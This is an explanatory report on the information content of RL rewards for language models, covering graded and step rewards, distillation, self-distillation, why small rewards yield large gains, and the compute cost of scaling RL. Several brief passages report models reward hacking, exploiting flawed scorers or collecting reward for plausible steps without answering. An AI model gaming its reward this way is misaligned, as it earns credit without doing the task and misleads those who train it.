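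Cai and colleagues found that steering vectors, LoRA and full fine-tuning did about equally well when they trained the original model to imitate one that behaved only slightly differently. As the difference grew, full fine-tuning came out ahead, followed by LoRA and then steering vectors. Steering vectors also worked badly in the layers near the output, where the useful correction depends more on the particular token. This suggests that how large an update is needed depends on how far training has to move the model's behaviour, and that mathematics problems the base model can often already solve are an easy case for small updates.

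Low-rank methods can also make training less stable. Zhu and colleagues found that PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the strongest directions in each weight matrix, gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA. When they pushed updates along those directions, for example by raising the learning rate, training often collapsed early. Schulman and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA tolerated a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning, so the instability may be specific to the directions that PiSSA favours.

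In long tasks with tools, the text that the tools return also carries information. At 150,000 bits of tool text per episode, as in the earlier example, 37 episodes would supply as many bits as a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B can hold. Only a small part of that would normally reach the weights, but it is no longer possible to tell in advance from the number of episodes that a small adapter will be enough.

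## Ways of giving the model more feedback per episode (2025 and 2026)

The limit of one bit per episode holds when the only feedback is a single pass-or-fail score. Developers can instead grade an attempt on a scale, score each step, predict the outcome before the attempt ends, have a stronger model score every token, or train on the error messages from a failed attempt. Any extra information has to come from a person, another model or the environment. Some of these methods add no information and only make better use of the rewards the model already gets.

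### Graded scores

The information in a score depends on how many values it can take and how likely each one is, not on how many bits a computer uses to store it. Suppose a checker runs 20 tests on a program and reports how many pass. The score has 21 possible values, so it holds at most 4.4 bits. It usually holds less, because tests on the same program tend to pass or fail together. If half of all attempts fail every test, 40% pass every test and the other 10% are spread evenly across the scores in between, the score holds about 1.8 bits, compared with 0.97 bits for a verdict on whether every test passed.

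Essays and letters have no tests, so a person or a language model has to grade them, and graders make errors. If the quality of the attempts and the grader's errors both follow bell curves, a grade provides

½ × log₂(1 + (s/e)²)

bits about quality, where s is the spread of quality among the attempts and e is the spread of the errors. That is half a bit when the two spreads are equal, and 1.7 bits when quality varies three times as much as the errors. For a grade to provide 32 bits, quality would have to vary about 4 billion times as much as the errors.

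Like a pass-or-fail verdict, a graded score does not show which part of an attempt was good.

DeepSeek used two graded rewards when it trained R1. The first was the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the right language. A program can calculate this from the attempt alone, so it adds no information about which answer is correct. It reflects DeepSeek's preference for readable reasoning, and it slightly lowered performance. The second was a helpfulness score from a reward model. DeepSeek trained that reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared, so the information came from another model. DeepSeek used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scorer.

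### Scoring each step

A process reward model is a second model that scores each step of an attempt. In the earlier example of adding up the multiples of 3, it could give the miscount a low score and the recount a high one. Twenty pass-or-fail step scores hold at most 20 bits. That information comes from the scorer's training data, usually people's labels or the results of many other attempts.

DeepSeek tried step rewards while developing R1 and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

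1. General reasoning does not divide neatly into steps.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
3. The model learns to exploit the scorer, and retraining the scorer costs compute and complicates the training process.

Step scores helped to choose among finished answers, but DeepSeek judged that their benefit in large-scale RL was small compared with the extra compute they required. DeepSeek reported no scores for these attempts and warned that the failures do not rule the methods out.

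The collapse that Gernitis saw with step scores illustrates the first and third problems. He treated each new line as a step, and each token's update depended on the sum of all the step scores still to come, so answers with many lines produced very large updates. The spread of the advantages peaked at about 9 around training step 28, compared with 0.64 when each answer got one verdict. Accuracy collapsed much later, near training step 79. The scorer was not given the correct answer, so the model could keep getting reward for plausible steps without giving an answer. Averaging the scores instead of summing them might have prevented the large updates, so the result is evidence only against this way of using step rewards.

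### Estimating the outcome before the attempt ends

A value function for a language model estimates, at each point in an attempt, the chance that the attempt will succeed. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.5, rises to 0.6 after a sensible first step and drops to 0.1 after a miscount, and the attempt then fails. The changes are +0.1, −0.5 and −0.1, which sum to −0.5. An ordinary policy gradient with a baseline of 0.5 would give every token an advantage of −0.5. With the value function, each step instead gets its own change as its advantage, so most of the penalty falls on the miscount.

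In text-only training, the value function learns from the rewards of earlier attempts, so by the data-processing inequality its estimates contain no more information about correct answers than those rewards do. It can still help by using each bit better, and it can save compute if the software stops attempts that are almost certain to fail. However, the value function is usually a second network that takes up a lot of memory. GRPO avoids the need for this network by comparing attempts at the same question.

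DeepSeek also tried to use value estimates to guide a tree search, as AlphaGo had done. The training had three stages:

1. The model wrote its reasoning in tagged steps, so that the search could explore different continuations from each step.
2. A value model guided the search to an answer.
3. The answers it found trained both the language model and the value model, and the process began again.

The search had far more continuations to consider at each step than a search in a board game does. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations per step, but the search then sometimes got stuck on poor lines of reasoning. The method also needed an accurate value model, which was hard to train. DeepSeek concluded that search can improve a finished model's answers with a good value model, but that getting a model to improve repeatedly through its own searches remains a significant challenge.

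### Letting a stronger model score every token

On-policy distillation takes its feedback from a stronger "teacher" model. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes the method:

1. The student, which is the model in training, writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token gets its own reward, log π_teacher(xₜ) − log π_student(xₜ).
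4. A policy gradient update uses these rewards as the advantages.

If the student gave a token a probability of 1/2 and the teacher would have given it 1/32, the reward is −4 bits. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero. Averaged over the student's own text, the penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

One example uses a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student model treated it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning. The final answer was also wrong but got almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from the reasoning before it.

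The teacher only has to read the answer, which is much faster than writing one. Training can also use unfinished answers, because it does not need a final grade.

Thinking Machines Lab reported that this distillation method used 50 to 100 times less compute than outcome RL. The lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics problems, using a rank-128 LoRA adapter, then trained the original base model to match the resulting teacher. The student reached the teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps, whereas RL had taken 70. Distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, which account for the rest of the saving.

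This comparison leaves out the RL run that produced the teacher. If we include it, distillation adds 1% to 2% to the compute, and it saves compute only once a developer trains a second model. The student also started from the same base model as the teacher, so it could not learn more about correct answers than the teacher had learned from its rewards. The experiment therefore measures how much less compute it takes to copy a strategy than to discover one. Thinking Machines Lab has a similar interpretation, that RL uses most of its compute to search for strategies and little to learn them.

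A larger or better-trained teacher can also save compute when it already exists for other reasons. The developers of Qwen3 compared two ways of continuing from the same kind of starting point:

| Training | 2024 AIME score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a teacher's written answers | 55.0% | not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

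In its version of this experiment, Thinking Machines Lab estimated that distillation took about a ninth of the FLOP that RL would need. In another run, the lab trained the student on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, and the student roughly matched the teacher's AIME score. A student cannot learn competition mathematics from one problem, so nearly all the information must have come from the teacher.

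The method's main limitation is that it depends on a teacher. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on the AIME. A model of the same size fine-tuned on 800,000 answers from R1 reached 72.6%. But R1 had to get its ability from RL, and DeepSeek expects that going beyond existing models may take stronger base models and more RL. A developer training the strongest model available has no better model to copy, although it could still combine the skills of several specialist models.

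A teacher's style can also be a poor fit for the student. In Gernitis's experiment, distillation scored about 10 points lower than RL with a single verdict per answer. The teacher's answers averaged about 3,200 tokens, roughly twice the student's limit. Distillation also rewards the student for resembling the teacher, not for being correct. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about later research, reports that the per-token signal is surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

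### Turning error messages into targets

A failed program often produces an error message that identifies the line where it stopped and the input that caused the failure. That message can contain hundreds of bits, but an ordinary policy gradient uses only the verdict. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed a method called SDPO that uses the message without needing a stronger teacher:

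1. The model attempts a question, and the environment returns feedback such as an error message.
2. The software adds the feedback to the question and gives both to the same model, which now serves as the teacher.
3. The teacher does not write a new answer. It recalculates the probability of each token in the original attempt, given the feedback.
4. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards the new ones.

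In one example, the question asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the model's function includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model assigns a lower probability to the code that sets the end of the range, and its probabilities for the rest of the answer hardly change, so the update mainly affects the mistake.

The environment supplies the added information, but the model must be able to use it. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the teacher relies entirely on its existing ability to interpret feedback. SDPO beat GRPO by more on larger Qwen3 models than on smaller ones, and did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

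Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent programming-contest problems. With Qwen3-8B, SDPO scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The extra reading pass adds little compute. A variant that averaged the token scores into one number per attempt also beat GRPO, so some of the gain came from the extra information and some from directing it to particular tokens.

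The teacher's input usually included more than the error message. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the software added that solution. After 60 steps, the model scored 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful solutions alone and 48.3% with both.

SDPO can also run on tasks that return only a pass-or-fail reward, by using the successful solutions alone. The model gets no extra information in that case, so any gain has to come from better use of the rewards. Hübotter and colleagues tested two models on science and tool-use tasks, giving each method five hours on the same four GPUs. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SD-Zero, a related method described in the survey *A Brief Overview* (2026), shows the model its own attempt and the pass-or-fail reward, then trains it on the revised answer.

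Error messages are most useful on problems the model has never solved, where every pass-or-fail reward is zero. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine problems on which 64 attempts by the original model had less than a 3% chance of producing a solution, and trained the model on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model. They included only problems that at least one of the methods solved, so we can learn little from these figures about problems that none of the methods could solve.

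### Whether self-distillation teaches general skills

A weakness of the LiveCodeBench comparison is that Hübotter and colleagues trained and evaluated on the same problems, using half of each problem's tests for training and all of them for evaluation. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with half the problems held out of training. The table shows how accuracy on the held-out problems changed after 200 steps.

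| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training problems after 80 steps, which matches the original result. GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps on both Qwen models, but not on Olmo. SDPO also produced fewer distinct solutions to each problem, which suggests that it was memorising solutions.

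Adhinarta and colleagues only partly reproduced the science and tool-use results. They trained Qwen3-8B on one of five subjects at a time and tested it on all five. On the subject used for training, accuracy averaged about 66% with SDPO and 67% with GRPO. But in four of the five cases, SDPO lowered accuracy on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. Hübotter and colleagues had found slightly less loss of general ability with SDPO than with GRPO, but they measured it with different tests after training on code.

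In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) suggest that self-distillation can hurt reasoning because a model that has seen the solution writes with more confidence than one that has to find it. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems with and without a full solution. Without it, the answers averaged 13,054 tokens and 183 expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "perhaps". With it, they averaged 1,873 tokens and 9 such expressions. Training on 800 correct answers written with the solution cut the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training on 800 correct answers written without it left the score at 51.0%.

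When Kim and colleagues trained a model with SDPO on mathematics problems with full solutions, its AIME score fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised the same model's score slightly. The score fell less when the solutions included only the short write-up and not the reasoning. More information therefore made the teacher more accurate but made its behaviour a worse example for a student that has to work without the solution.

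Adhinarta and colleagues also tested OPSD, a similar method in which the teacher sees a reference solution. Seeing the solution barely changed the probabilities the teacher gave each token. Most of the gain came from running the teacher, but not the student, in the mode that reasons at length before answering, so the student mainly learned to imitate that mode.

They also compared the direction of each method's updates with the policy gradient on unseen problems. A small update raises the expected reward only to the extent that it follows the policy gradient. Updates based on a teacher would match the policy gradient if the teacher favoured exactly the answers that earn reward. On the Qwen models, the updates from SDPO and OPSD followed the policy gradient less closely than GRPO's did, and often pointed away from it.

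These results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a much larger commercial run that used textual feedback. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained Composer 2.5 on episodes that can last for hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, the mistake hardly affects the final reward, because the model may make hundreds of valid calls in the same episode. The training software therefore inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. For that turn, it then moves the probabilities the model gives without the hint towards those it gives with the hint.

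Such a hint concerns one turn and does not reveal the answer to the task, so it should be less likely than a full solution to teach the model unwarranted confidence. Cursor also kept the ordinary reward for the whole episode. It published no comparison with a run without the hints, so their contribution to the finished model is unknown.

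## Why a few bits of reward can produce large gains (2026)

RL on language models is often fast, even though rewards supply so little information. Ten training steps of the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero supply at most 5,120 bits, about what a 640-character paragraph takes up on a disk. Yet ten steps of RL can noticeably raise a model's score on a task, while ten steps of pretraining barely change what it can do. A few hundred or thousand steps of RL can take a model from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding.

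The AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed an explanation in July 2026. He had at first agreed with Ord's reasoning and could not see why RL kept working. He still thinks the count of bits is correct, but argues that it leaves out what the bits are about.

### Relevant bits and a nearby goal

Millidge's explanation, which he calls speculative, is partly that a larger share of the information in a reward is relevant to the task. Most of the predictions a model makes in pretraining have little to do with whether an attempt at a task succeeds. For example, the loss penalises a wrong guess between "therefore" and "so" like any other, even though the choice doesn't affect a solution's answer. A reward depends only on success, so almost all of its information is useful to someone who only wants the task done, while most of the information from pretraining is noise.

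The rest of the explanation is that a strong base model already knows the language, the facts and many ways of solving problems, so a small change in the right direction can be enough. Rewards could not teach a model a language from scratch, because that would take far too many bits. Millidge uses this to explain why the Atari agents of the 2010s, which had to learn everything from the game score, needed so much more practice than people.

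He compares RL's sudden gains with what happens when developers lower the learning rate late in pretraining. Until then, noise in the updates keeps the weights from settling. Lowering the learning rate reduces the noise, and the loss drops sharply within hundreds or thousands of steps. That improvement is spread thinly over everything the model predicts, whereas RL concentrates its gains on one kind of task.

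Ord had already accepted that some bits are more useful than others, but relevance alone cannot explain R1-Zero's gains. Its pretraining supplied about 8 million times as many bits as its rewards. The rewards could have supplied more relevant bits only if fewer than one pretraining token in 8 million concerned mathematics or code. That is under 2 million tokens, or about ten textbooks, and the pretraining text certainly contained more. In Millidge's account, the nearness of the goal must therefore explain much of the gain.

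The claim that a reward is all signal also describes the reward itself better than it describes the model update, which applies that reward to thousands of tokens that had no effect on the outcome. Millidge acknowledges that this makes the signal highly variable, but he gives no measurements to show whether it is noisier than pretraining's.

### Training on a model's own successes

Millidge's main evidence is that supervised training on a model's own successful attempts works less well than policy gradients. Supervised training computes a loss on every token, so by the count of bits per token it should work much better. Because the text is the same in both cases, he concludes that the objective explains the difference in results.

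Supervised training on a model's own successful attempts uses the same information as reinforcement learning. The model wrote the attempts itself, so the only new information is which ones passed, at most one bit per attempt. This kind of supervised training lacks the information density of pretraining, so counting bits gives no reason to expect it to outperform reinforcement learning.

The two updates are also closely related. For one question with success rate p, the average gradient over the successful attempts is

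E[∇ log π | success] = (1/p) × E[r × ∇ log π]

The baseline cancels on average, so the expectation on the right is the policy gradient for that question. Both methods therefore push the weights in the same direction on average. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) likewise describes STaR, a 2022 method that trains a model on its own correct reasoning, as approximating a policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0. Adhinarta and colleagues prove a related result for a single question, using an ideal teacher that is the model itself with the probability of rewarded answers raised. Supervised training on that teacher's answers, distillation towards it and the policy gradient all push the weights in the same direction.

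Differences can still build up over many steps. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these differences matter by training two models on mathematics problems, with four attempts per problem. One method, RAFT, keeps the correct attempts and trains on them as if they were ordinary text. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

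| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO, a policy gradient with a value function | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

On the Qwen model, RAFT produced 88% of GRPO's gain and RAFT++ produced 99%. Self-training improved faster during the first 100 to 200 rounds, before GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute self-training's later slowdown to a rapid loss of variety in the model's answers. One likely cause is that RAFT trains on every attempt at questions the model already solves every time, which makes whatever wording those attempts contain more likely, while GRPO gives them an advantage of zero.

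Unlike RAFT, RAFT++ corrects for the fact that a slightly older version of the model wrote the attempts. This correction added 3.8 points on Qwen. The gain fits another of Millidge's observations, that RL on language models is very sensitive to stale attempts and to tiny numerical differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them. Atari agents, by contrast, learned well from old recordings. He suggests that any systematic error pulls a highly trained model away from its finely tuned state, while an agent that starts from nothing has much less tuning to lose.

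*HexIt* (2026) reports that self-training clearly outperformed policy-gradient methods at dividing solid shapes into six-sided blocks. The policy improved when it was trained to copy its own accepted attempts, but every policy-gradient method made it worse, and PPO and GRPO collapsed unless a safeguard stopped them early. Even with this safeguard, which ended training after 20 of 1,000 planned steps in each round, the policy had lost between a third and more than half of its wins by the third round. The comparison was small, and every method used the project's fine-tuning settings, which may not suit policy gradients.

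Millidge is therefore right that policy gradients usually perform better, but the gap is small and does not show that the objective is more efficient per bit. Who wrote the training text matters more. In *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model generally learned a new task better from a teacher's worked answers than from its own successes. A teacher's answers contain information the model does not already have.

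### How rewards make a rare method common

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, built a toy task in which one can follow exactly how a few bits produce a large gain. The input is a row of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. The training examples come in two forms:

- A long example multiplies the numbers one at a time and writes down every running product before stopping.
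- A short example gives only the final product.

A neural network learns the long form easily, since each step multiplies just two numbers. Learning to produce the final product in one step is believed to take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the row. The model therefore copies the mixture in its training data. If a quarter of the examples are long, it writes a long, correct answer a quarter of the time and guesses otherwise, so it is right in 62.5% of attempts.

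It does worse if it always chooses the likeliest next token. Every long answer begins with the first number in the row, and so does half of the short ones, by chance. Having written that number, the model continues only if long answers outweigh those short ones. If p is the share of long examples, this requires

p > (1 − p)/2, or p > 1/3.

When less than a third of the examples are long, the model always stops early and is right half the time. With rows of 50 numbers and a quarter of the examples long, it was still doing this after more than 10 million training sequences.

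RL got it to 100% after very few further sequences, and its answers grew from 1 number to 50. In the simplest version, each round keeps only correct attempts and trains on them. Every long attempt survives, but only half of the short ones do, so the odds of a long answer double:

pₙ₊₁ = 2pₙ / (1 + pₙ)

Each round doubles the odds of a long answer, which amounts to one bit of evidence in favour of working step by step. Starting from 1%, the share of long answers rises to 2%, 4%, 7%, 14%, 24% and 39%, passing the threshold in six rounds. Crossing the threshold takes under six bits of evidence because the same change works for every row of numbers. The training runs used many more than six verdicts, even though the change requires little information.

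Tsilivis and colleagues assume that the training text already contains correct worked examples, even if they are rare. If a model has not learned from those examples, RL has nothing to amplify. When they repeated the experiment with multiplication, RL raised accuracy from nearly 0% to 100% in several settings. In the hardest setting, with seven-digit numbers and worked steps in only 10% of the examples, the model never learned to write out the steps, and RL failed too. They also tested Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, with worked reasoning in 5% of the fine-tuning examples. RL quickly raised it to the level of a model whose examples all contained reasoning. The model then kept improving, and its answers stopped resembling the examples, probably because it was drawing on methods from its original pretraining.

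### Whether RL adds abilities or draws them out

The toy task supports a common reading of RL, that it mainly makes models use their existing abilities more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, coding and problems with images. They used Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, gave each model many attempts at each problem, and measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right.

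The RL-trained models solved more problems than the base models with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

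An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. It scores 2% with one attempt per problem, and 92% when it gets 128 attempts and needs only one to succeed. If RL makes it solve 60 of the problems every time and the other 40 never, it scores 60% on both measures. Most users would prefer the RL-trained model, although it can solve fewer of the problems.

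Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of 25 such GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one valid line of reasoning. They also found that a base model gave high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, though they checked only two problems. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, and the base model still overtook the RL-trained model when training used 32 attempts per question instead of 8. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, raised a model's score at every k.

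Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined the internal features of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model during RL on mathematics. Most of the change was in about ten features, and those that RL strengthened mostly controlled formatting, such as step breaks and answer markers. RL raised accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% under a grader that required the answer in a particular format. Adding the strengthened features to the model from before RL raised accuracy to 19.2%. Under a grader that ignored format, accuracy changed much less.

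Du and colleagues also took 29 GSM8K problems that a mathematics-specialised Qwen got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but it solved them in 23.5% of single attempts, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. When Du and colleagues trained the first model for 2,000 further steps, its accuracy under the lenient grader rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which formatting cannot explain.

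A problem's difficulty for a base model can be measured in bits. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the "filtered model", which is the base model with its wrong answers removed. Of all models that are always right, it is the closest to the base model. If the base model succeeds with probability A, filtering multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1/A, so the distance between the two models is log₂(1/A) bits. This distance is 2.1 bits for a problem the base model solves 23.5% of the time, 7 bits for one it solves once in 128 attempts, and infinite for one it can never solve.

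Dymetman also explains why RL narrows a model's answers. A model that always writes the same correct answer earns the same pass-or-fail reward as one that keeps all its variety. His toy example has three correct answers. If the optimiser barely penalises departures from the base model, a model that is right 98% of the time and writes one answer 88% of the time scores higher than one that is right 93% of the time and keeps almost the same mixture of correct answers as the base model. The form of the reward can therefore narrow the range of answers, even if RL has added new abilities elsewhere.

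Replies to Yue and colleagues vary in strength. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that RL kept three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters ahead of their base versions at every number of attempts per problem up to 16. Sixteen attempts are too few to settle the question, since the curves usually cross later. In ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues ran RL for much longer than usual and reported gains on letter puzzles that the base model did badly on. Such runs train on a broad mixture of tasks, so it is hard to tell what was new.

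Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, removed that doubt with puzzles no model could have seen. They adapted a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots, and invented a programming language for the solutions. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test cases in 128 attempts each. That is 12,800 failures, so its success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Ordinary RL got nowhere, because every reward was zero. Sun and colleagues then trained in two stages:

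1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of tests a program passed. Complete solutions stayed below 1%.
2. They switched to a reward for passing every test. For about 450 steps almost nothing changed, and then the success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

The extra information in the first stage came from the tests, as the bit count would suggest for a problem far beyond the base model's ability. Training first on a related family of puzzles also worked, but training first on an unrelated family of equal difficulty did not. On a harder family, even partial credit failed.

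*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reconciles these results with controlled experiments. RL raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Ordinary mathematics and code don't meet the first condition because pretraining covers them heavily. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, lists both studies in which RL only compressed a model's answers and studies in which it produced solutions absent from the base model.

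The dispute is partly about degree. Yue and colleagues note that with enough attempts even random tokens would eventually produce a solution, so no ability is strictly absent from a base model. Abilities differ in how many bits of information the model needs to reach them, and RL usually reaches those that need few. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found that on synthetic logic problems, richer forms of logic took disproportionately more RL to reach the same depth of proof.

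### Whether the gains stay narrow

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord suggests that RL's shortage of information limits the breadth of a model's abilities but not their depth. DeepMind's Atari agents became superhuman at single games, but learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. Its Go program could not have played noughts and crosses. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, so a better score on one test used to come with gains on many others. As developers rely more on RL, he expects models to show fewer abilities that surprise even their makers, and a gain on one benchmark to be a weaker sign of improvement elsewhere.

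Sun and colleagues tested how far RL gains generalize. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving shapes, using 6,000 basic problems of six kinds, and then tested it on other problems.

| Test problems | Solved after RL |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70% to 85% |
| Easy (one level harder) | 50% to 75% |
| Medium | 15% to 50% |
| Hard | under 10% |
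| Two trained skills combined | 60% to 70% |
| New kinds of motion, such as perfectly repeating paths | near 0% |

The model had solved almost none of the combined problems before RL, so the skills transferred, but only to problems built from parts it had practised. Sun and colleagues think code makes such combinations easier, because a program can join two existing modules.

Evidence from 2026 is also mixed. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the other. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three problems and on standard tests. The best evidence here against Ord's hypothesis comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that RL on mathematics improved results on BoxNet, an unrelated puzzle, and that the gain persisted even over 1,024 attempts. But Adhinarta and colleagues found that GRPO training on one science subject barely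 helped on the others.

Millidge also expects narrow gains, but for a different reason. He thinks pretraining does not generalise far either, and only seems to because predicting the next token of ordinary text covers so many tasks at once. His account therefore implies that RL on a very wide range of tasks would produce broad gains, which developers could get by building more training environments. Ord's implies that spreading the same few bits over more subjects would leave little for each. Testing this would require varying the range of tasks while holding the number of rewards fixed, which none of these experiments does.

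### What the count of bits limits

In text-only RL, the number of bits in the rewards limits how much new content they can teach. The biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li invented each contain about 47 bits of facts, so all of R1-Zero's rewards, used perfectly, could teach a model at most about 113,000 of them. The real number would be far lower, because learning whether a blind guess at a birth date is right provides almost no information. Changing the objective or using a larger model doesn't remove this limit. A developer who needs a model to learn many unrelated facts has to give it text that contains them.

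The number of bits doesn't limit how much each bit can improve a model's performance. In the task with rows of numbers, going from long answers a quarter of the time to long answers every time is a change of 2 bits, and it raises accuracy from 62.5% to 100% on every possible row. In one of the biographies, 2 bits would narrow a person's month of birth from twelve possibilities to three.

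## What further reinforcement learning would cost (to December 2026)

RL's inefficiency matters little while RL uses a tiny share of training compute. A developer that uses 1% as much compute on RL as on pretraining can increase RL tenfold and add only 9% to its total training compute. If it uses equal amounts on both, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

### Why the early gains were nearly free

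Set the cost of pretraining at 1 and the cost of RL at s, so that the whole run costs 1 + s. If RL grows m-fold and pretraining stays the same, the total cost grows by a factor of

(1 + s × m) / (1 + s)

| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute (s) | Total cost with 10 times more RL | Total cost with 100 times more RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09× | 1.98× |
| 0.1 | 1.8× | 10× |
| 1 | 5.5× | 50.5× |

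Ord uses numbers like those in the top row to explain why o3 was good value. Suppose RL raised OpenAI's total from 1.01 times the pretraining compute for o1 to 1.1 times for o3. By his reading of the charts, getting the same gain from longer answers would have taken about three times as many tokens and tripled the cost of every use. DeepSeek's published GPU-hours imply that s was about 0.04 for R1-Zero, so ten times as much RL would have made that whole run about a third more expensive.

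Ord thinks scaling up RL stops being cheap near parity, when RL uses as much compute as pretraining (s = 1). In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 with a chart of the pretraining and RL compute behind recent Grok models. Ord read the chart as a sign that Grok 4 had reached parity. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached it but were probably close.

The formula leaves out some costs. It uses the same price per operation for RL and pretraining, although generating episodes uses the hardware less efficiently. It also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI examined the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and found that final runs take a minority of the compute budget for research and development. If the final run were a quarter of that budget, making it 5.5 times as expensive would roughly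 double the budget.

### A GPT-sized gain from RL alone

Ord's exchange rate implies that RL compute would have to grow 1,000,000-fold to match the gain from one step in the GPT series, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. He calculated that for Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs in its Colossus datacentre, xAI would have to replace each GPU with five new datacentres the size of Colossus, and the run would use five years of the world's electricity production.

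How implausible the projections look depends on the exponent, which is disputed. The table reduces Ord's figures to match the growth that exponents of 2 and 1.5 imply.

| Growth in RL compute | Exponent | Total training cost, starting from parity | Datacentres the size of Colossus | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000× | 1.5 | 500× | 1,000 | about 2 days |
| 10,000× | 2 | 5,000× | 10,000 | about 18 days |
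| 1,000,000× | 3 | 500,000× | 1,000,000 | 5 years |

Ord multiplied the whole run by a million, but only half of a run at parity is RL, so the hardware and electricity would be about half of what the last two columns show.

If a run at parity costs $500 million, the three rows come to $250 billion, $2.5 trillion and $250 trillion. The last is more than twice the world's annual economic output. A large industry could conceivably spend the first amount, but it is far more than one company would pay for one model. It is also poor value compared with pretraining, since 100 times more pretraining from the same starting point would make the run only about 50 times as expensive.

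Cheaper computing would eventually make some of these runs affordable. Forethought estimated from Epoch AI's figures that the cost of a given result falls fourfold a year. If that continues, the 500-fold run would take about four and a half years to fall to the cost of today's run, and the 500,000-fold run would take about nine and a half.

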